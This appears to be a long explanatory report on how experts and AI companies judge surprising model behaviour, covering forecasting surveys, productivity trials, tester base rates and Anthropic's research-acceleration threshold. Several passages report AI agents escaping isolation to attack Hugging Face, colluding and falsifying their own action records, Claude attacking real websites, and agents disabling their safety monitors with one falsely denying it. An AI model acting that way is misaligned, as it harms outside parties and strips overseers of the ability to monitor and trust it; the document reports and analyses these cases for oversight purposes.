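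The institute is now building a longer record through monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces. The panel's members disagree a lot. The median forecast for the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first time the institute repeated a question, which came from the panel's first survey. If it keeps repeating questions, outsiders will be able to see how quickly experts change their minds when AI surprises them.

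One dramatic result is also weak evidence of how well an expert forecasts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI. An expert who gave this sort of event a 10% chance by 2027 was not necessarily wrong, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. To judge whether an expert's probabilities are accurate, we would need their forecasts on dozens of questions.

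### Guessing the result of an experiment

Benchmark forecasts are about how well models perform, but a rule about surprises would also need experts to judge how models behave. Betley and colleagues tested this kind of judgment before they published their discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in general. They gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers didn't know which results were real.

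According to Owain Evans, who led the team, the researchers who rated the results found the real ones highly surprising, especially the model's hostility to humans and its praise of Hitler. This design addresses hindsight bias because the raters could not adjust their answers to fit what had happened. They also rated results that the team had made up, which provides a baseline for their surprise. But "highly surprising" is a rating and not a probability, and the comparison depends on which false results the team chose. If those were dull, almost any striking result would have stood out.

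A result can surprise experts and still be predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that they could largely predict which questions a model would answer maliciously after harmful training. Before that training, they measured how closely the model's internal activity on each question resembled its activity on the training examples. They already knew that the phenomenon existed, which made it much easier to know what to measure. The surveyed researchers' surprise was still useful because it correctly indicated that the field's expectations were missing something.

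Ordinary users also expect a model to choose as they would. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), researchers preregistered their main analysis and a target of 300 participants, then asked people to predict GPT-4o's decisions. The participants tended to project their own choices onto the model. They were not experts, and people who work with models every day may do this less. If testers do it at all, they will be surprised whenever a model's choices differ from their own, whether or not those choices are what its developer intended.

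### Feeling faster while going slower

Programmers' estimates of their own speed provide striking evidence that experts misjudge AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. Each programmer listed real tasks from a project they knew well and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A computer then decided at random, with equal odds, whether they could use AI for that task. Together they completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

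The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they thought AI had saved them 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. Outside experts did no better, even with a detailed description of the study. Economists forecast a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would mean that the programmers were wrong to think they had saved a fifth of their time. They had themselves recorded how long each task took, and these records showed the slowdown, but their overall impression at the end did not.

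We should not conclude that AI still slows programmers down. METR (2026) began a larger follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers. The ten from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real improvement was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and some people refused to take part. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

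People still report much larger gains than these. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Typical answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. They may also have overcorrected, or do different work. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

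Some of the optimism is justified. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot with a single task and no group working without AI, but it suggests that people who feel that newer models help them more are right, even if they misjudge how much more.

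There is similar evidence about security, which is closer to safety than speed is. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 48 studies, cites one in which people with AI assistance wrote less secure code but felt more confident. A tester's confidence that an update is safe could be misplaced in the same way. The number of people asked also matters. METR notes that the staff surveys in Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

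### Twenty-two flags, three faults

Even a fairly good tester will mostly raise false alarms if serious faults are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company prepares 100 model updates and 5 of them hide a serious fault. Its testers use each update and flag it if something feels wrong. If they flag 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, they will raise 3 correct alarms and 19 false ones.

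They therefore flag 3 of the 5 faulty updates and 19 of the 95 sound ones. That makes 22 flags, of which 3 are right. In symbols, the chance that a flagged update is faulty is

*P*(fault | flag) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

A flag raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 14%. If the testers feel that nothing is wrong, the chance falls to 2.6%, since 2 of the 78 unflagged updates are faulty. Both feelings are informative, but neither is close to conclusive.

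This is reliable enough to trigger an investigation. If a thorough investigation takes three days and always finds any fault, investigating the 22 flagged updates would take 66 days and find 3 faults. Investigating 22 updates at random would take just as long and probably find only one. The signal would make the company's investigators nearly three times as productive, so ignoring it would be a mistake.

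A tester's feeling that something is wrong is a poor basis for blocking a release. If a flag alone blocked release, the company would hold back 19 sound updates to stop 3 faulty ones, and 2 more faulty ones would still go out. It could release each sound update after an investigation found nothing wrong, with a delay of three days. But if it first had to explain why each one felt wrong, some might never be released, because there would be no fault to find. Blocking 19 sound updates might still be worthwhile if each fault could cause a disaster, but then the company should also worry about the 2 faulty ones that the testers missed.

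The answer depends heavily on the invented rates, as the table shows for 1,000 updates.

| Assumption | Faulty updates flagged | Sound updates flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as above | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 14% |
| Testers flag only 5% of sound updates | 30 of 50 | about 48 of 950 | 39% |
| Only 1% of updates are faulty | 6 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 3% |
| Two testers must independently flag an update | 18 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 32% |

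Requiring two testers to agree removes most false alarms, but it also misses almost two-thirds of the faults. It would work less well in practice, because testers at the same company share many expectations and would tend to make the same mistakes.

To replace the invented rates with measured ones, a company would have to define a serious fault in advance and record every tester's judgement before release. It would then have to investigate some of the updates that nobody flagged, to learn how many faults its testers miss. Some of OpenAI's testers correctly felt that a 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but to judge how reliable that feeling was, we would also need to know how often they had felt it about updates that turned out fine.

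Collecting enough real faults could take years. If testers flagged 3 of the first 5 faulty updates, their true detection rate could be from about 15% to 95%. A quicker method would be to plant known faults in copies of a model, mix these with sound copies, and ask testers to pick out the faulty ones without telling them how many there are. If they found 30 of 50 planted faults, the range would narrow to roughly 45% to 74%. But the planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and a company can only plant the kinds of fault it has already thought of.

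## What has happened when models surprised the people who built them?

First impressions of surprising models have sometimes been right, but they have also overstated or understated what happened. Some of OpenAI's testers rightly had a vague feeling that something was wrong with an update. Some people at Anthropic thought a new model had made major research contributions on its own, but the contributions were smaller than they first looked. Outsiders who investigated OpenAI's most serious incident found it much worse than they had assumed. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of the behaviour in any of these cases, so "surprise" here means either a person's feeling or a departure from what the developer intended.

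### The update that felt slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before the release. Automated tests covered skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests focused mostly on how a malicious user could do harm. Expert staff also talked to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's.

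The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' feelings alone, and it chose to release it.

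By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI has partly explained the model's sycophancy by how it was trained. Engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. The company called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward to see whether the flattery went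 away.

The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the vibe checks (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). OpenAI also called the release "the wrong call". This is easier to say in hindsight, because before the release the company knew only that some testers disliked something they could not name. It could have spent a few days asking them to collect the answers that bothered them, which might have revealed the pattern.

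OpenAI then promised to block launches "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when an A/B test looks good. It also said it would consider stopping a release over problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability, and would add tests for sycophancy.

There is little public evidence about whether OpenAI has kept this promise. The closest example is from August 2026, when the company was preparing to release Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that test results "in addition to expert assessments" led the company to conclude that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. It then tightened its security. The experts' opinions counted, but they were about a capability and agreed with the tests. OpenAI's promise was about cases where testers are uneasy about a model despite its good scores.

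OpenAI may have held back updates like that without outsiders knowing, since companies rarely announce products they decided not to release. If it has broken the promise, outsiders would probably find out only after an update went wrong and the company admitted, as it did in 2025, that some testers had been uneasy.

### Breakthroughs that shrank

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In the first few weeks, there were several claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic had to take these seriously because its safety policy includes a threshold for models that could roughly double the pace of AI research.

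Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that when the company followed up each claim, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

Anthropic acknowledges that it introduced some selection bias by concentrating on positive claims. If a researcher had taken credit for an idea that came from the model, nobody would have followed it up. The method could therefore correct exaggerated claims but was unlikely to find any of the model's contributions that people had missed.

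The company's staff survey had a similar weakness. Anthropic asked 18 people about the model's strengths and limitations. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions. If it had spoken only to the people who said yes, the numbers could have fallen but not risen.

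Even if the 18 respondents were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, a single yes would be consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of all technical staff agreeing. The survey is decent evidence that most staff did not think the model could replace a junior colleague, but not of much more.

Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, on average. METR's trial with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge this. Anthropic took the estimate seriously but did not conclude that research was moving four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It calculated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much extra productivity.

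The model had beaten the scores Anthropic set for top human performance on every task in its automated research tests, so the tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold of concern. The decision about whether it had crossed that threshold rested mainly on the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has the final say on such questions. After talking to employees and observing their work, the officer concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic calls this an informed judgement but admits that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

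To give outsiders some idea of the basis, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. One user asked it to make a program run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. Another user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, and kept finding errors after twice asking it to check its facts. These are real weaknesses, but a researcher with the same habits might still speed up a laboratory's work considerably.

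An outside test gives the officer's judgement some support. The testers gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, work that would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. But Mythos Preview was poor at judging its own ideas and drew overconfident conclusions. It had too little time to run many experiments, though, so it might have done better under other conditions.

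Anthropic says that human researchers were responsible for the advances behind the model's unusually large gains. This is an explanation by training, and the company interviewed the people involved to confirm it, but it gave the details only to outside reviewers because they were commercially sensitive research. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. (It did restrict who could use Mythos Preview, but this was because of the model's hacking ability.)

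The two companies treated human judgement differently. OpenAI released GPT-4o because it trusted favourable measurements over its testers' unease. Anthropic used one officer's judgement to conclude that a model was less capable than its scores suggested. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders can check neither the officer's impression nor the GPT-4o testers' feeling.

### The attack that looked worse up close

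Closer investigation weakened the claims about Mythos Preview, but it showed that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was bigger than first thought. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when its agents escaped their isolation and attacked OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed weeks earlier, in late May, that an agent was communicating and using the internet in ways it was not allowed to. In early July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not understand the significance of what the first team had seen in May.

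The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems within a few days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what the agents had been doing, and OpenAI announced its involvement two days later.

OpenAI then invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who spent six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Before the researchers' visit, people had believed that only one or two did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and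 files.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later listed five things she had been "very wrong about" at the start. She had underestimated how many agents were involved and how much they communicated. She had assumed they were stealing answers, but they already had a way to work them out and were mostly trying to learn how the automated marking worked. Some agents had risked failing their own tasks to help the others. The agents had also put considerable effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, with some success in about 7% of the transcripts the team examined.

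Cotra's surprise is better evidence than a general feeling of astonishment because she lists specific beliefs that proved false. She wrote the list afterwards, but hindsight bias usually makes people remember being less surprised than they were. Her impression that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover is much harder to assess, since nobody has a scale for how close an incident comes to one.

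METR acknowledges that its investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says it flagged any removal that mattered to its conclusions. There was too much material to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

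According to OpenAI, the test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. This strongly suggests that the agents attacked partly because they were stuck on very hard or impossible tasks.

OpenAI also found that some kinds of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training reinforced them. Unauthorised communication rose too. The company believes it began when agents carried over habits from training in which they were supposed to work together. Both explanations attribute the model's tendencies to its training, and they rest largely on trends that rose together. OpenAI did not identify the mechanism inside the model, and it wrote only that the reinforced cheating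 "may have contributed".

The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But engineers had improved that monitoring using what they learned from this incident, so it would be surprising if it missed the same behaviour. It is still unclear how well it will catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run those models.

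One of the new rules puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. When the monitoring raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Some people described the reverse in the Starliner programme, where critics felt they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe. But the rule applies only to automated alerts, so it would not have helped the team that saw something odd in May. For cases like theirs, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

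OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August and released Astra eight days later, without waiting to explain the agents' behaviour completely. It had added safeguards and found some likely causes, and judged that this was enough.

### When the obvious explanation falls short

Anthropic searched its records for similar behaviour and found four incidents in 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave it a real connection. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's actual website in four runs.

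Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation can't have been the only cause of the attack. The mistaken connection had looked like a complete explanation, because an agent that thinks it is in a simulation has no reason to expect that it will harm anybody. Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it clearer to the model that the situation was not simulated. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, and attacked anyway.

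Anthropic still considered the incidents limited in severity. The models had kept to their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop. They had worked alone and never tried to hide what they did. The company thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Within weeks, Anthropic had to report problems outside hacking exercises. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in October that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and while staff were using it. Some of the sites belonged to the US government. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) adds that the company planned better monitoring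 and more frequent reports.

Cutting off a model's internet access works whether or not anyone understands the behaviour, so a company can do it immediately. But the company will then learn less from its tests about how the model behaves on the real internet, where customers will use it.

Later that month, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents doing routine programming had weakened the systems that monitor them. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the security team because someone had earlier told it not to send messages. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that an agent running on Astra had removed a monitor from a program while adapting it to match another program, then told the user it had not done so. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring turned off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI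 says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". One possibility is what OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent removes whatever seems to be in the way of finishing a task. The other is that the models tend to avoid being monitored. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

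The false denial is harder to reconcile with the benign explanation, since removing a monitor might help finish a task but denying it does not. Still, the denial isn't conclusive, because models can also give wrong accounts of what they did without intending to deceive, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked how it adds.

OpenAI is building evaluations to test its models for this propensity. A useful one would compare tasks where the monitoring gets in the way with tasks where it doesn't. Over-persistence would be the better explanation if agents disable the monitoring only when it is an obstacle, but OpenAI would have a much more serious problem if they also disable it when they gain nothing. Astra had already been on sale for a month while the company was investigating this unexplained propensity.

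### Doubts among the staff

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that by November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and in internal tests the models had proved difficult or impossible to control. Some staff thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

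The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of them outside the two companies. It doesn't show what share of employees agree, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But these sources had more specific complaints than the GPT-4o testers did. They described models that hid their reasoning entirely or wrote misleading accounts of it for human monitors. An investigator with access to the test records could check these claims.

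OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for this, because the model most responsible for it was internal.

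### The surprises nobody reports

The GPT-4o update shows that experienced testers can sense a fault that good measurements have missed. Neither this case nor the others can show how often that happens, because each became public for a reason related to its outcome.

We know about the GPT-4o testers' unease because the update failed and OpenAI had to explain why. If it had gone well, the company would have had no reason to mention that some testers had doubts. Hugging Face made the July attack public before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. Anthropic described the shrinking claims about Mythos Preview as part of its case that the model had not crossed a threshold. As VandeHei and Allen point out, the companies largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour. Published cases will therefore overrepresent surprises that led to harm and include hardly any that came to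 nothing.

Anthropic disclosed how many records it searched, which companies rarely do. It found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. This rate could easily mislead, because many of those transcripts may have given the model no opportunity to attack a real system. It would be more useful to know how often Claude attacked real systems when it was doing a hacking exercise and had a real internet connection by mistake. The search would also have missed any misbehaviour it was not designed to recognise.

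METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A complete log could show how often agents misbehave and whether anyone had noticed signs beforehand, but it would leave out updates that felt wrong to a tester and turned out to be fine.

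## Which surprises already trigger testing or restrictions?

Very few surprises trigger testing or restrictions. Most of the rules that AI developers follow apply based on a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, or its size, usually measured by the computing power used in training. The clearest exception is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If progress is unexpectedly fast, the company investigates why, and whether the threshold applies depends on the explanation it finds.

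### Four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers models that can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. The third threshold covers models with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and the fourth covers AI that automates research.

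The weapons thresholds apply whether or not anyone expected the ability. A model that could guide a student through making nerve gas would meet them even if Anthropic had predicted that ability exactly and traced it to a single chemistry textbook.

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any covered by its earlier public analyses. If it deploys a model internally and decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic compares the new model with earlier models, not with a forecast, so a jump in ability that it had planned for a year would count, but an unexpected skill in a small, weak model would not.

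These are duties to analyse and publish. Earlier versions of the policy contained stronger commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that version in February 2026, and Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model depend on what its competitors do.

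Anthropic had already weakened one threshold in October 2024. Originally, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. After the change, reaching that level only required the company to test the model further and speed up its preparations. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it first considered, required the stronger safeguards.

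### Twice the expected speed

A model can cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a roughly competitive cost. The other is what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would otherwise have expected, and double the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
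- It is plausible that automated research is largely responsible, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more hardware together have the same effect in a normal year as multiplying computing power by 9, a year at double the rate would have the same effect as multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9).

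Progress at twice the expected rate is a surprise in the strict sense. Anthropic then has to explain it by looking at how its staff built the models and how much AI helped them. If the cause was a brilliant human idea or a huge new data centre, the threshold doesn't apply, however fast the progress was.

AI need only be a "plausible" cause of the acceleration, so Anthropic doesn't need proof before it has to act. If progress doubled and nobody at the company could explain why, AI would be hard to dismiss as a plausible cause, and Anthropic would probably have to conclude that it had crossed the threshold. The lack of an explanation matters more here than anywhere else in the policy.

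Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop a release. Anthropic plans to respond with much stronger security, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic checks of its models' propensities. It would also need an outside reviewer for any risk report whose public version left out important information. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop such a model, it would have to delay its own until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The company could meet that condition with good security and monitoring, without explaining how the model works.

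### Dividing one slope by another

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a test for whether its progress had sped up. It applied the test to Claude Mythos Preview. The test uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results by a method called item response theory. In a common form, this method assumes that

*score* ≈ 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once, so a model can get a score without being tested on every benchmark. Anthropic used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own.

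The company then plotted its models' abilities against time, including only models that beat all their predecessors. It picked an earlier model as a possible turning point, fitted one straight line to the results before that model and another to the results after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

Suppose a company's best models scored 130 in January 2024, 145 in January 2025 and 160 in January 2026, a gain of 15 points a year. If its next model scored 175 in July 2026, the score would have risen 15 points in half a year, a rate of 30 points a year. That would be double the earlier rate, the doubling described in Anthropic's policy.

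Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the turning point and found that the slope after it was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. With the turning point at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the turning point at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later line depended almost entirely on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months apart. Because the range includes 2, Anthropic could not tell from this test whether the rate of progress had doubled.

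Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. If *a* is 0.2, a model 20 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2%, and one 30 points above it scores 99.8%. A ten-point difference in ability then changes the benchmark score by less than two percentage points, which a few lucky answers could hide. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic recalculated the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and found large margins of error for Mythos Preview. The company thought the choice of benchmarks was the biggest source of uncertainty.

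Anthropic also checked for false alarms by recalculating the scores at each earlier release, using only the data available at the time. If every earlier model had also looked like a turning point when it came out, Mythos Preview looking like one would mean little. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend, though the size of the gap varied a lot with the data and method. The test is fairly good evidence that one model was above the trend, but one model isn't enough to establish that later ones will keep up the pace.

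### Four reasons not to count it

Anthropic gave four reasons for deciding that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. The most important was its conclusion, from interviews with staff, that the gains came from human researchers working without significant help from AI. Anthropic describes this as its most direct evidence and the evidence it is least able to support publicly. Outside reviewers saw the details, but the system card includes no verdict from them on this point, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's account.

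The company also argued that a model's score on the test reflects the research that went into building it, so if AI had accelerated that research, an earlier model would have been responsible. This is correct, but it means that by the time an acceleration shows up in the scores, the model that caused it may have been in use for months.

The remaining reasons concerned Mythos Preview's effect on research. The productivity gains its users reported implied less than a doubling of overall progress, and contributions first claimed as major proved smaller when the company examined them.

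Some of the reasons address different questions. If the account of human research is wrong, the other arguments could still show that Mythos Preview was not the cause, but then a model Anthropic had already released might have crossed the threshold. The case against that possibility depends largely on the interviews.

Anthropic had been relying on judgement before this test existed. On 10 February, when it published a report on the risks of Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to publish sabotage risk reports for all its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. This was sensible because the extra work didn't depend on a judgement the company found difficult.

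### When two changes cancel out

The Mythos Preview card argued that the trend test works best for ruling out acceleration. If overall progress had not accelerated, Anthropic could be reasonably sure that AI was not accelerating it. Three months later, the company faced a case in which that conclusion did not follow.

Suppose human researchers are running out of easy ideas, and without AI, progress would slow from 15 points a year to 7. If AI does enough of the research to keep it at 15, the line on the chart stays straight and nobody is surprised, even though AI has more than doubled the rate of progress.

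Anthropic decided in July that this would not cross the threshold. It reasoned that the forces slowing research might keep offsetting the help from AI, so progress could well continue at the same rate. The threshold is meant to detect the beginning of runaway improvement, in which AI builds better AI faster and faster, and steady progress is some evidence against that. But it would be poor evidence that people are still doing most of the research. A regulator that also cared about that would have to ask who did the work rather than wait for a surprise.

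Anthropic has rewritten this definition repeatedly. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities overall. In the July changelog, it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that writes a rule about surprises should expect to revise it, though outsiders will find it harder to trust revisions made after a surprising result.

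### The models that followed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card compares both models with a straight line through eight earlier ones, up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead.

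thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. If so, the jump was a single step up that later models of ordinary size would not repeat. That is a reasonable reading of the chart, but Opus 4.7 can't show whether Mythos Preview went on to speed up research. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, and much of the work on the new model must have come earlier.

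Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 155.5 points on a smaller set of benchmarks, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Neither Opus model changed the ratios of 1.86 to 4.3, because the test counts only models that beat all earlier ones. The ratios therefore can't fall until Anthropic releases a model that scores higher than Mythos Preview, even if every other model follows the old trend exactly.

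Later results were also reassuring. Anthropic's *claude fable 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 was on the expected trendline and well below the level of the company's engineers, and that METR's outside testing was consistent with this. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, was not more capable overall than Fable 5. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, it still judged the risk from automated research to be low.

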